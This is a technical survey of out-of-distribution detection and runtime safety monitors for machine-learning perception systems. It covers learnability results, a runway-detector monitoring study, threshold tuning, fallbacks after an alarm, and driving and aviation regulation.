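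Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs close to the examples that defined it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

The objection to ensembles is that adding familiar training data leaves the models less room to disagree, even about inputs that remain as unfamiliar as before. In a test with planes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in a classifier's last layer, and detection got worse as they added familiar data. But they kept all the earlier layers fixed. Separately trained networks can learn different features and may keep disagreeing, so the test doesn't show whether full ensembles have the same problem.

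### When detection can be learned at all

Another method might avoid the faults of the ones that Li and colleagues tested. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what any method could achieve. In their setup, an algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. Each possible situation has its own source of familiar inputs and its own source of unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if, as n grows, one algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error that the available classifiers could achieve in each situation. This has to hold for every possible share of unfamiliar inputs, because the share is unknown.

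Detection is not learnable if the set includes every possible situation. One obstacle is overlap, which means that both sources can produce the same input. With the bell curves centred on 0 and 2, the cut-off with the fewest errors is 1 if half of all inputs are unfamiliar and 3.3 if only 1% are. The familiar examples contain no information about how many inputs will be unfamiliar, so no algorithm can choose a cut-off that is best in both cases.

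Removing the overlap does not solve the problem. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and an input that falls into one could be rare but familiar, or unfamiliar. The same training examples can be consistent with either possibility. The extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detection is still not learnable across all situations without overlap if the available classifiers have limited complexity, as ordinary neural networks generally do, and there is no limit on how many different inputs they can accept as familiar.

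Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions. One is that only finitely many inputs are possible and the available classifiers are flexible enough. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but even at CIFAR size there are 256^3,072 of them, so a guarantee that holds only as examples accumulate is of little practical use. If familiar inputs can come from only a limited list of sources, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those sources, a single classifier can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany them. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

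Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful result by letting the number of examples needed vary from one situation to another. Lack of overlap is still not enough, but detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones, or if the sources don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly. In the first case, the algorithm can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as training examples fill the familiar region. This algorithm is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

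Filling that region can take more examples than anyone could collect. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals creates ten billion cells, and image classifiers use hundreds or thousands of features. Assuming the minimum distance also excludes the hardest inputs, because near misses are by definition close to familiar ones.

All these results concern guarantees. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to beat guessing without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter, because for any score, a source could produce only the inputs that the score ranks as most familiar. Inputs from real cameras and microphones aren't chosen to defeat a detector, so a score with no guarantee can still be useful, but only tests on realistic inputs can establish that.

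### Pretraining on many more classes

If a classifier lacks the features that separate dogs from cats, one solution is to start from a model that has already learned them. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used vision transformers pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k collection. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.85, the previous best, to more than 0.96. Pretraining on unlabelled data and changing the network also raised the AUROC on a genomics test, but from 0.66 to only 0.77.

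Li and colleagues agree that pretraining helps but dispute that it solves the problem. The largest model they tested was pretrained on 142 million pictures, and its oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle at every model size. In a wider comparison of 54 models, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for some of the best models, which had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from that collection, so these models had already seen its classes. The result of Fort and colleagues may have a similar explanation, since planes, dogs and trucks are common subjects of pictures.

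This is a legitimate advantage for a deployed system. A cat-and-dog classifier built on a model trained on thousands of aeroplane images is much better at detecting an aeroplane. Of the replies to Li and colleagues, pretraining has the strongest experimental support, but it should help least with things that are rare in any training data, such as a newly discovered disease.

### Stating which unfamiliar inputs to expect

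The impossibility results don't rule out a detector that makes assumptions about the source of unfamiliar inputs. In *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) defend comparing p(x) with the density of x under a distribution chosen to represent those inputs. They consider this likelihood ratio the principled approach, while many papers present it as a fix for density models.

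The stand-in does not have to be exact. In the example with two bell curves, the developer only has to guess the direction correctly, not the distance. Any stand-in with a mean above 0 makes larger numbers more suspicious and achieves the optimal AUROC of 0.921, while one with a mean below 0 reverses the ranking and gives 0.079.

With one number there are only two directions, but a classifier's features allow vastly more. Lee and Kang derived how much a linear detector loses when it meets a different unfamiliar collection from those used to fit it. Let Δ be the difference between the average features of the new collection and those of familiar pictures, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the corresponding average difference for the fitting collections. The loss of separation is

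‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ),

with lengths and angles adjusted for how much the features normally vary. The loss is zero if the collections differ from familiar pictures in the same direction, and total if the directions are at right angles. This formula predicted the measured losses closely, with a correlation of 0.975 over 274 combinations of detector inputs and ImageNet classifiers.

The directions differed a lot for detectors that could respond to an input's closeness to particular classes. Their average cosine was 0.418, which means losing more than half of the separation. The average was 0.910 for detectors that used the distances without identifying which class each distance belonged to, so hiding the class names removed much of what made each collection distinctive.

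Even so, on new collections, the linear detector that Lee and Kang fitted to the full features beat VarRatio by 0.025 in AUROC on ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-100. VarRatio uses no unfamiliar data. The losses shrank as Lee and Kang added collections, and were still shrinking when they had no more collections to add. Restricting the expected inputs therefore works if developers can collect a broad sample of them, which may be realistic for a factory with a known list of faults. Li and colleagues doubt this is realistic for self-driving cars, because each surprise on the road is different.

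Engineers can also state the restriction in writing. Hodge and colleagues count anything outside a system's operational design domain, the written conditions under which it is meant to operate, as out-of-distribution. If the conditions for a driverless taxi exclude heavy smoke, its developers know that they need a smoke detector and can test one. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, also object to defining the term as any difference in distribution, and offer a template for researchers to state which kinds of shift their work covers. A written scope lets engineers test a detector, but it doesn't ensure that a score can identify inputs outside that scope.

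### Judging a detector by the errors it catches

No definition based on the training distribution alone can identify which differences matter. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density model that distinguishes breeds will then score every dog as far more unusual than any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

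In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guerin and colleagues (2022) propose judging a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, regardless of where the inputs came from. In their experiments, good results on out-of-distribution tests could give a false impression of safety, and those tests did not identify the monitor best at catching errors.

This criterion weakens some of the evidence against output-based scores. Accepting a sentence pair from an image caption is not a failure if the model judges the pair correctly, and rejecting a familiar photograph with several objects may be reasonable if the classifier is likely to choose the wrong one. But the monitor for the classifier of planes, cats and trucks fails by either standard, because the classifier mislabels every dog that the monitor accepts.

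## Unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and what happens after an alarm

The safety argument assumes that models fail on unfamiliar inputs without warning. A model is always wrong when it has no label for the object in the input, but it may still be right when a familiar object merely looks different. Guerin et al. brightened CIFAR-10 pictures to three levels and tested a network that had classified 93.7% of the originals correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at the mildest level, 55.2% at the next and 37.9% at the strongest. A monitor that rejected every mildly brightened picture would discard about four correct answers for each mistake it prevented.

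### Operating conditions, training data and model scope

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of runtime monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. An operating-condition monitor checks whether the system is within its written operating conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), for example by comparing an aircraft's GPS position with the approved approach path. A distribution monitor checks whether the input departs from the training data. A model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model's answer is wrong.

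Guerin et al. define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it answers correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. Two networks trained on the same pictures share a training distribution but make different mistakes, so they have different scopes.

An input can be inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector developed for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it and may be almost absent from the training pictures. Training data can also fall outside the ODD, as 36% of the original training images did in Dario and colleagues' runway study.

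A model can also be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. In Guerin et al.'s experiment, the network still recognised one cat at the strongest brightness but misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog. A perfect distribution monitor would have rejected the cat picture and accepted the frog picture. A runway detector may similarly find the runway in a foggy image and miss it in an ordinary one.

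Operating conditions are also a poor guide to whether a model's answer is right. An aircraft slightly to one side of its approved path has left its operational design domain (ODD), even if the camera has a clear view and the model finds the runway. And a model can fail on a common road sign in good weather because it didn't learn that sign properly in training.

Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that look only at the input. MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance, KNN and ViM are therefore model-scope methods, because they use the classifier's features or outputs. Guerin et al. instead use the two terms for two ways of testing the same detector. OOD tests measure whether it rejects unfamiliar inputs, and model-scope tests measure whether it rejects wrong answers. Their distinction is more useful for reading published results, since most papers have tested these scores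 only on unfamiliar inputs.

### Errors that a perfect detector would miss

Guerin et al. tested how much safety a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would provide. They could simulate one because they knew where every test picture came from. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones: three collections of new classes, three changes of appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to make a classifier fail. They used two networks for each pairing, which gave 54 tests.

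In the 18 tests with new classes, every rejection by the perfect detector prevented an error, but its median recall was below 93%. In at least half of these tests, it therefore missed more than 7% of the network's errors. All the missed errors were on familiar pictures, which a perfect detector accepts by definition. When the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

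Those percentages depend on what share of the test pictures are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier labels 93% of familiar pictures correctly, and only 1% of the pictures it receives belong to new classes. In 10,000 pictures, it makes 100 errors on new classes and 693 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would catch the 100 errors on new classes, about 13% of the total.

The detector could still be worth having. Developers can measure the 7% error rate on familiar pictures before release and decide whether it is acceptable, but they can't do the same for inputs they have never collected. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs keeps the measured error rate relevant. The system still needs some other protection against errors on familiar pictures.

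Tests on unfamiliar inputs can also favour the wrong monitor. Guerin et al. compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of training pictures and rejects anything outside them. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious of the six when they tested how well the monitors caught wrong answers, but not when they tested how well the monitors caught unfamiliar inputs. The benefit of adding ReAct to the MSP or energy was also clearer in the tests on wrong answers.

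One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and these outliers made the boxes much larger. Leaving out misclassified training pictures when building the boxes took almost no extra effort and raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. An aircraft could use the runway's place in the picture to work out its own position. The pictures were synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio and came from LARD, a dataset of runway approaches.

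The written operational design domain (ODD) required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and an aircraft inside an approach cone. The cone ran from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles along the approach and limited the aircraft's path and tilt. Dario and colleagues kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 training images that came from inside the cone. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of these, covering 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, covering five other runways, for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways, one per image.

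The detector draws a box around the runway. Dario and colleagues counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered, a stricter threshold than the usual 50%. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place, and 20.2% of the images were errors.

The operating-condition monitor compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the limits of the cone. The distribution monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the picture if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor, a version of Outside-the-Box, learned the normal ranges of the detector's last-layer values from correct detections only.

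Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, had proposed three measures of what a monitor contributes. Dario and colleagues apply them to n separate images as follows:

- safety gain = (wrong answers rejected) / n
- residual hazard = (wrong answers accepted) / n
- availability cost = (correct answers rejected) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's own error rate. Availability cost is lower than the false-alarm rate because it is a share of all images, not only of those the model gets right. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

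| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Operating conditions and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
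| Distribution and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the system rejects 40.8% of the images, and the detector had handled about three-quarters of those correctly. The detector is wrong on 17.7% of the images the system still accepts.

Most of the fall in residual hazard comes from rejecting so many images. A monitor that rejected 40.8% of them at random would reduce it to 12.0%. The three monitors' safety gains nearly add up, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other, but the gains of three random monitors would nearly add up too. On this test set, being outside the approach cone or having an unusual brightness was only weakly related to whether the detector was wrong. The model-scope monitor was more informative, as the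 detector was wrong on about 38% of the images that monitor rejected, compared with 22% for each of the others.

Suppose accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, and rejecting a wrong answer does no harm. The model-scope monitor is then worth using if c is above about 1.7. If c is above about 4.7, rejecting every image does the least harm, because too many of the accepted answers are wrong. An undetected error during landing could easily be more than 4.7 times as harmful as a rejected correct answer, so this detector would need to be far more accurate before any of these monitors could make it useful.

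An operating-condition monitor is also meant to keep a system from acting outside the conditions for which engineers have shown it to be safe, and these figures don't capture that purpose. Dario and colleagues deliberately chose a simple distribution monitor to illustrate the principle, and a better one might do more. They conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

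### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with fog, extra brightness, two kinds of blur and random noise, each at three strengths. Fog is outside the written ODD, but the operating-condition monitor couldn't detect it because its only inputs were the aircraft's position and tilt, so they tested only the other two monitors.

| Fog | Model's error rate | Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
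|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24.2% | Distribution | 8.9% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Light | 24.2% | Model scope | 5.0% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Medium | 26.1% | Distribution | 19.9% | 6.2% | 58.7% |
| Medium | 26.1% | Model scope | 5.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Heavy | 29.3% | Distribution | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Heavy | 29.3% | Model scope | 8.0% | 21.3% | 9.0% |

In heavy fog, the detector still read 70.7% of the images correctly. The distribution monitor caught nearly all the errors, but only by rejecting 94.7% of the images. Using both monitors reduced the residual hazard slightly further, to 0.9%, at an availability cost of 67.2%.

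Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. It may be acceptable for one aircraft with another way to land. But fog affects every aircraft approaching an airport, so they would all lose the system at about the same time, much as the power cut in San Francisco made many Waymo cars send requests for help at once.

Frosted blur caused the opposite problem. At medium strength, it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6%, but the distribution monitor rejected only 19.4% of the images, about as many as without blur. This left a residual hazard of 32.7%. The monitor could detect only changes that affected the four properties it measured.

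Strong random noise made the detector wrong on 81.6% of images. The distribution monitor rejected all of them, but the model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. This supports the claim that models can fail without any sign of it, at least in the values this monitor used. Dario and colleagues attribute the result to the model-scope monitor's dependence on the model, which the noise also disrupts. Amodei and colleagues had warned of this kind of shared failure in 2016. The monitor may also have had nothing to check in some images, because a detector that finds no runway produces no box.

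### Setting a threshold for unknown threats

A developer can't tune a monitor on examples of a threat that nobody has anticipated. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether examples of other threats are a good substitute. It used the same three familiar datasets and nine kinds of threat as Guerin et al., with two networks and four detection scores, and judged each monitor by whether it rejected wrong answers.

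For each threat, the researchers chose the threshold in four ways, using familiar pictures alone, familiar pictures plus examples of that threat, familiar pictures plus examples of the other eight threats, or all of these together. Familiar pictures alone can be enough because the classifier gets some of them wrong, and the developer can look for the threshold that best separates those errors from the correct answers.

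Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold that maximised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In 116 of 864 experiments, that threshold rejected every picture. This can happen when errors make up most of the tuning data. If 80% of the answers are wrong, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

They then tried balancing the numbers of wrong and correct answers before maximising F1. They also tried a different measure, the g-mean:

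g-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Specificity is the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of 0 and therefore a g-mean of 0. Compared with the g-mean, balanced F1 produced monitors that caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers.

Examples of the actual threat gave the best thresholds. When there are none, Dang and colleagues recommend using familiar pictures alone and maximising the g-mean. This gave a higher g-mean on the test data than adding the other eight threats and maximising balanced F1, and F1 did not differ significantly. Adding the other eight threats made the threshold worse even when the examples included the actual threat.

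The likely reason is that different threats produce very different scores. The monitor scores some altered pictures as unusual even though the system answers correctly, and scores some attacks as normal even though they cause errors. Mixing threats spreads out the scores of both correct and wrong answers, which moves the threshold away from the right value for any single threat. Dang and colleagues suggest that examples from a narrower category, such as adversarial attacks, might work better, but they did not test this.

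The tests compare how often one strategy beats another, so they don't show how much safety a developer would gain. The g-mean also gives equal weight to the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers kept. Engineers who know how much harm each kind of mistake does should consider that when choosing a strategy. They still have to guess how common the threat will be, because the expected harm depends on that too.

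### What can follow an alarm

Safety gain counts every rejected error as a success, but a rejection makes the system safer only if the fallback is safe. Testing the whole system is one way to include the fallback. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes tests in which engineers replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous actions it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

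The simplest response to an alarm is to abstain, which works if something else can do the job. A runway detector could withhold its answer while the pilots use other instruments or abandon the landing. At 140 knots, an aircraft 3 nautical miles from the runway has about 77 seconds left, but at 0.08 nautical miles it has about two. The runway study's approach cone includes both distances, so an alarm that is harmless at 3 nautical miles could come too late at 0.08.

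Human review is suitable for a medical scan that can wait an hour, but much less suitable for a moving car. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, but only while the vehicle is standing still, and the operator may not drive it. The car therefore has to deal with immediate danger itself before a person can help. The section "Unusual and borderline requests to language models" covers human review of flagged conversations.

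After an alarm, a simpler controller can keep the system running. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor predicts where each proposed command would lead. If the command would make the car unsafe or prevent it from completing its route, the car follows its lane and slows down instead. This works only if the car can still detect the lane. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, warns that one faulty sensor, model or clock can undermine both the decision to intervene and the fallback. Smoke blocking a car's camera, for example, could do this.

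Stopping is often the last resort. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) first looks for a recovery manoeuvre that passes a safety check. If it finds none, it brakes without checking the braking to the same standard. A car that brakes hard in fast traffic may be hit from behind, and one that stops in the wrong place can create a new hazard. The Zoox taxi stopped inside a fire scene and needed a remote operator's guidance to get out.

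If the vehicle has stopped in a bad place, the European regulation allows a remote operator to ask it to move to a better one nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

Robots have the same difficulty with stopping. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug. The robot can put the mug down only if it can safely reach a suitable surface. It then has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable before continuing the task, and it may still need help or have to give up.

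### Alarms that come too late

The time available often determines which fallback is possible. If a car travels at speed v, the system takes a time t to react and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a).

At 50 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop once the brakes are working. Each second of delay adds 14 metres. At 100 km/h, the braking distance is 64 metres and each second of delay adds 28. A remote operator who took ten seconds to understand the scene would add 139 metres even at 50 km/h.

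A more careful diagnosis takes longer, which can make a collision more likely. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that use models combining vision, language and movement, describes this as a trade-off between safety and delay. One method it covers returns a robot to an earlier safe state as soon as its movement stalls, without first working out what went wrong. More complicated mistakes, such as misunderstanding an instruction, need slower reasoning to detect.

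*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the first alarm. Its tests used LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a trained controller lands a spacecraft, with nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and a gradual change in how the craft moves. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166. A detector that never raised an alarm received the maximum delay of 334 steps.

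The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, predicted the spacecraft's next state and measured the error. It was also the slowest, with an average delay of 272 steps. A detector that summarised recent measurements had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but an average delay of only 49 steps. When the fault changed the strength of the spacecraft's movements, the first detector had an AUROC of 0.927 and a delay of 297 steps, while the second had an AUROC of 0.899 and a delay of 27 steps.

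The slow detector's threshold was the highest score it had given to normal data held out for calibration. Faults raised its scores, but often not above that threshold until late in the run.

A short detection delay can be as misleading as a high AUROC. For a fault that affected only the main engine, the fastest detector took 146 steps on average to raise an alarm, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. Its alarms probably had little to do with the fault. Mittag and colleagues advise developers to consider delay, AUROC and the false-alarm rate together.

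### Alarms that people stop heeding

People who get too many false alarms begin to ignore them or respond more slowly. This alarm fatigue is a familiar problem with bedside monitors in hospitals. Human review becomes less reliable as alarms increase, so a monitor that catches more errors on a benchmark can make the whole system less safe if it also raises more alarms.

In the runway study's unaltered images, about 76% of the three monitors' combined rejections were false alarms. A pilot who saw every alarm would soon learn that the detector was usually right when one sounded, and might then trust it when it was wrong. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms will be false even with a much better monitor.

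*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and vehicles, lists too many alerts, outdated information and badly chosen thresholds among the ways a monitor can fail. For every condition a monitor checks, the framework recommends that developers specify the required response, its deadline, and who is responsible for confirming or resolving the problem. Without a deadline and a responsible person, an alarm could be logged but never acted on.

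The framework also suggests watching for gradual decline. A robot that keeps changing its plans, takes longer over its tasks or needs help more often may be losing its safety margin, even if no single event is serious. One warning about the trend could replace dozens of separate alarms, but it would not help against a sudden danger. For that, the framework requires protection that runs on the machine itself and works without a remote service.

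### Rules for road vehicles and aircraft

Rules for road vehicles focus on operating conditions and fallback responses. The European Commission's regulation defines an operational design domain (ODD) by conditions such as weather, place, time of day and type of road. None of its definitions mentions training data. It defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that reduces risk in traffic by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. In bad weather, after a failure or at the edge of its ODD, a vehicle can also slow down, avoid a collision or ask a remote operator to intervene.

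Manufacturers seeking approval must describe how the vehicle stays safe during faults and in conditions outside its ODD, what its fallback strategy is, and when it requests help from an operator. The regulation's "critical scenarios" for assessing a vehicle include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. Legislators have amended the regulation since 2022.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185, on approving vehicles with automated driving systems, to the participating countries on 30 July. They adopt it unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

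Some automated cars need a person to take over when the system signals. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that covers what happens if this person doesn't respond. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulations, the car must then carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Driver assistance is different because the driver never hands over control. According to an official text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, such a system may not recognise some environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to remain in control at all times. The driver therefore monitors the system and serves as its fallback.

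The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance on machine learning that lists a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation as things to monitor during operation, according to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It opened them for a three-month consultation in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

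Developers still have to turn broad objectives into tests. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on translating a whole system's operating assumptions into requirements for its AI component. In the runway study, for example, the written conditions excluded fog, but the operating-condition monitor could not detect it.

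Valentin and colleagues built a monitor for the internal representation of a model that locates the corners of a runway. They broke the model's internal features down into 512 recurring patterns, and the monitor checks whether enough of the patterns that matter for the task are present. They call an image without enough of them "out-of-model-scope". Unlike in Guerin et al.'s use of the term, the model's answer for such an image need not be wrong.

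Using only 34 of the patterns, the monitor distinguished images containing the runway from images with all four of its corners out of view, with an AUROC of 0.96. Finding wrong answers among images that do contain a runway is harder. In those images, an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

A safety case also needs a plan for what happens after the immediate response. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers prepare an update strategy before deployment, setting out how they will assess the impact of an alert and correct its cause. While in use, the system should also record any breach of its safety requirements, because a breach can invalidate the argument for its approval.

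## Near misses and why they are hard to reject

A near miss belongs to none of a system's classes but resembles the members of one class about as closely as they resemble each other. To make this exact, choose a distance d(x, c) between an input x and a class c, such as the distance from x to the nearest training example of c. Measure that distance for new, genuine members of c, and let q_c be the value that 95% of them stay within. An input x that belongs to no class is a near miss for c if

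d(x, c) ≤ q_c.

A fox is therefore a near miss for the cat-and-dog classifier if it is no further from "dog" than an ordinary new dog could be. A detector that scores inputs by d and is set to accept 95% of each class also accepts every near miss, because it uses the same cut-off as the definition. To reject the fox while still accepting 95% of each class, the detector has to measure something other than d.

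The definition also depends on the classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, consider a classifier that has learned only "dog" and "vehicle". It may in effect separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat could count as either a new class or an unusual-looking animal.

### Close in meaning, in signal or in features

Two classes are close in meaning if they are neighbours in a hierarchy of concepts such as WordNet, where foxes and dogs are both canines. Two inputs are close in raw signal if their pixels or sound waves have similar brightness, texture or pitch. Javid and colleagues note that near-OOD pictures often share such low-level statistics with familiar ones. Two inputs are close in features if a model computes similar vectors for them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sorts test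 collections into near, mid and far using four distances based on CLIP's features. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a related measure, the probability that a classifier confuses the unfamiliar data with the familiar classes.

These measures can conflict. An Aqualung is breathing equipment and a scuba diver is a person, so WordNet places them far apart, but nearly every picture labelled "Aqualung" shows a diver wearing one. The mislabelled pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected include a cloudy sky labelled "wool", which has a similar texture but an unrelated meaning. Similarly, a spoken phrase that differs from a wake word by one vowel may mean something entirely different.

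An input's features can also move away from the training data while its meaning stays the same. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, one of ImageNet's classes. The classifier still labeled it correctly, with 98% confidence. The detector ViM ranked the original photograph as more in-distribution than 99% of a set of pictures from new classes, but it ranked the enlarged version above only 61.6% of them.

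Benchmarks differ in which of these measures they use. According to Park and colleagues, OpenOOD sorts datasets into near and far groups for CIFAR by similarity in meaning and appearance, but for ImageNet it sorts them by how hard they turned out to be to detect. The finding that detectors do worse on the near group for ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the groups were chosen.

### Three bell curves

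Suppose a detection score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for every kind of input, centred on 0 for familiar inputs, 1 for near misses and 5 for distant inputs. A detector that rejects scores above 1.645 rejects 5% of familiar inputs. This threshold is 3.36 standard deviations below the centre for distant inputs, so the detector accepts only 0.04% of them. But it is 0.645 standard deviations above the centre for near misses, so the detector accepts 74% of those.

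| Threshold | Familiar inputs rejected | Near misses missed | Distant inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 74% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | less than 0.001% |
| −0.645 | 74% | 5% | less than 0.001% |

Catching 95% of near misses means rejecting 74% of familiar inputs. The middle threshold gives the smallest sum of the two error rates, but it still misclassifies 31% of each group. Moving the threshold reduces one error rate only by raising the other. Rescaling the score doesn't help, because it leaves the inputs in the same order.

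An average over both kinds of unfamiliar input can hide the problem. If a test set contains nine distant inputs for every near miss, the detector with the threshold at 1.645 catches 92.6% of the whole set. A developer who saw only that figure would not know that the detector fails to catch three out of four near misses.

To reject only 5% of familiar inputs and accept only 5% of near misses, the score would have to separate the two groups by 3.29 standard deviations instead of one, which would raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99. Averaging several scores could achieve this. If n scores each separate the groups by one standard deviation and their random variations are independent, their average separates the groups by √n standard deviations, so reaching 3.29 would take 11 scores. Averaging doesn't help if the scores all rise and fall together. Better separation needs new information, which could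 come from features the current score ignores, another sensor or a person.

### Progress on distant inputs, little on near ones

Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 detectors on OpenOOD v1.5's near and far groups for ImageNet in *Don't Replace, Complement*. The table gives AUROCs for seven of them on a ResNet-50. The last column gives the results when Shin and Kim's own signal, PLUS, is added to each detector's score.

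| Score | Far-OOD | Near-OOD | Near-OOD with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.793 |
| Energy | 0.895 | 0.759 | 0.807 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.862 | 0.767 | 0.805 |
| KNN | 0.903 | 0.686 | 0.753 |
| ViM | 0.926 | 0.720 | 0.774 |
| ReAct | 0.937 | 0.774 | 0.809 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.951 | 0.747 | 0.782 |

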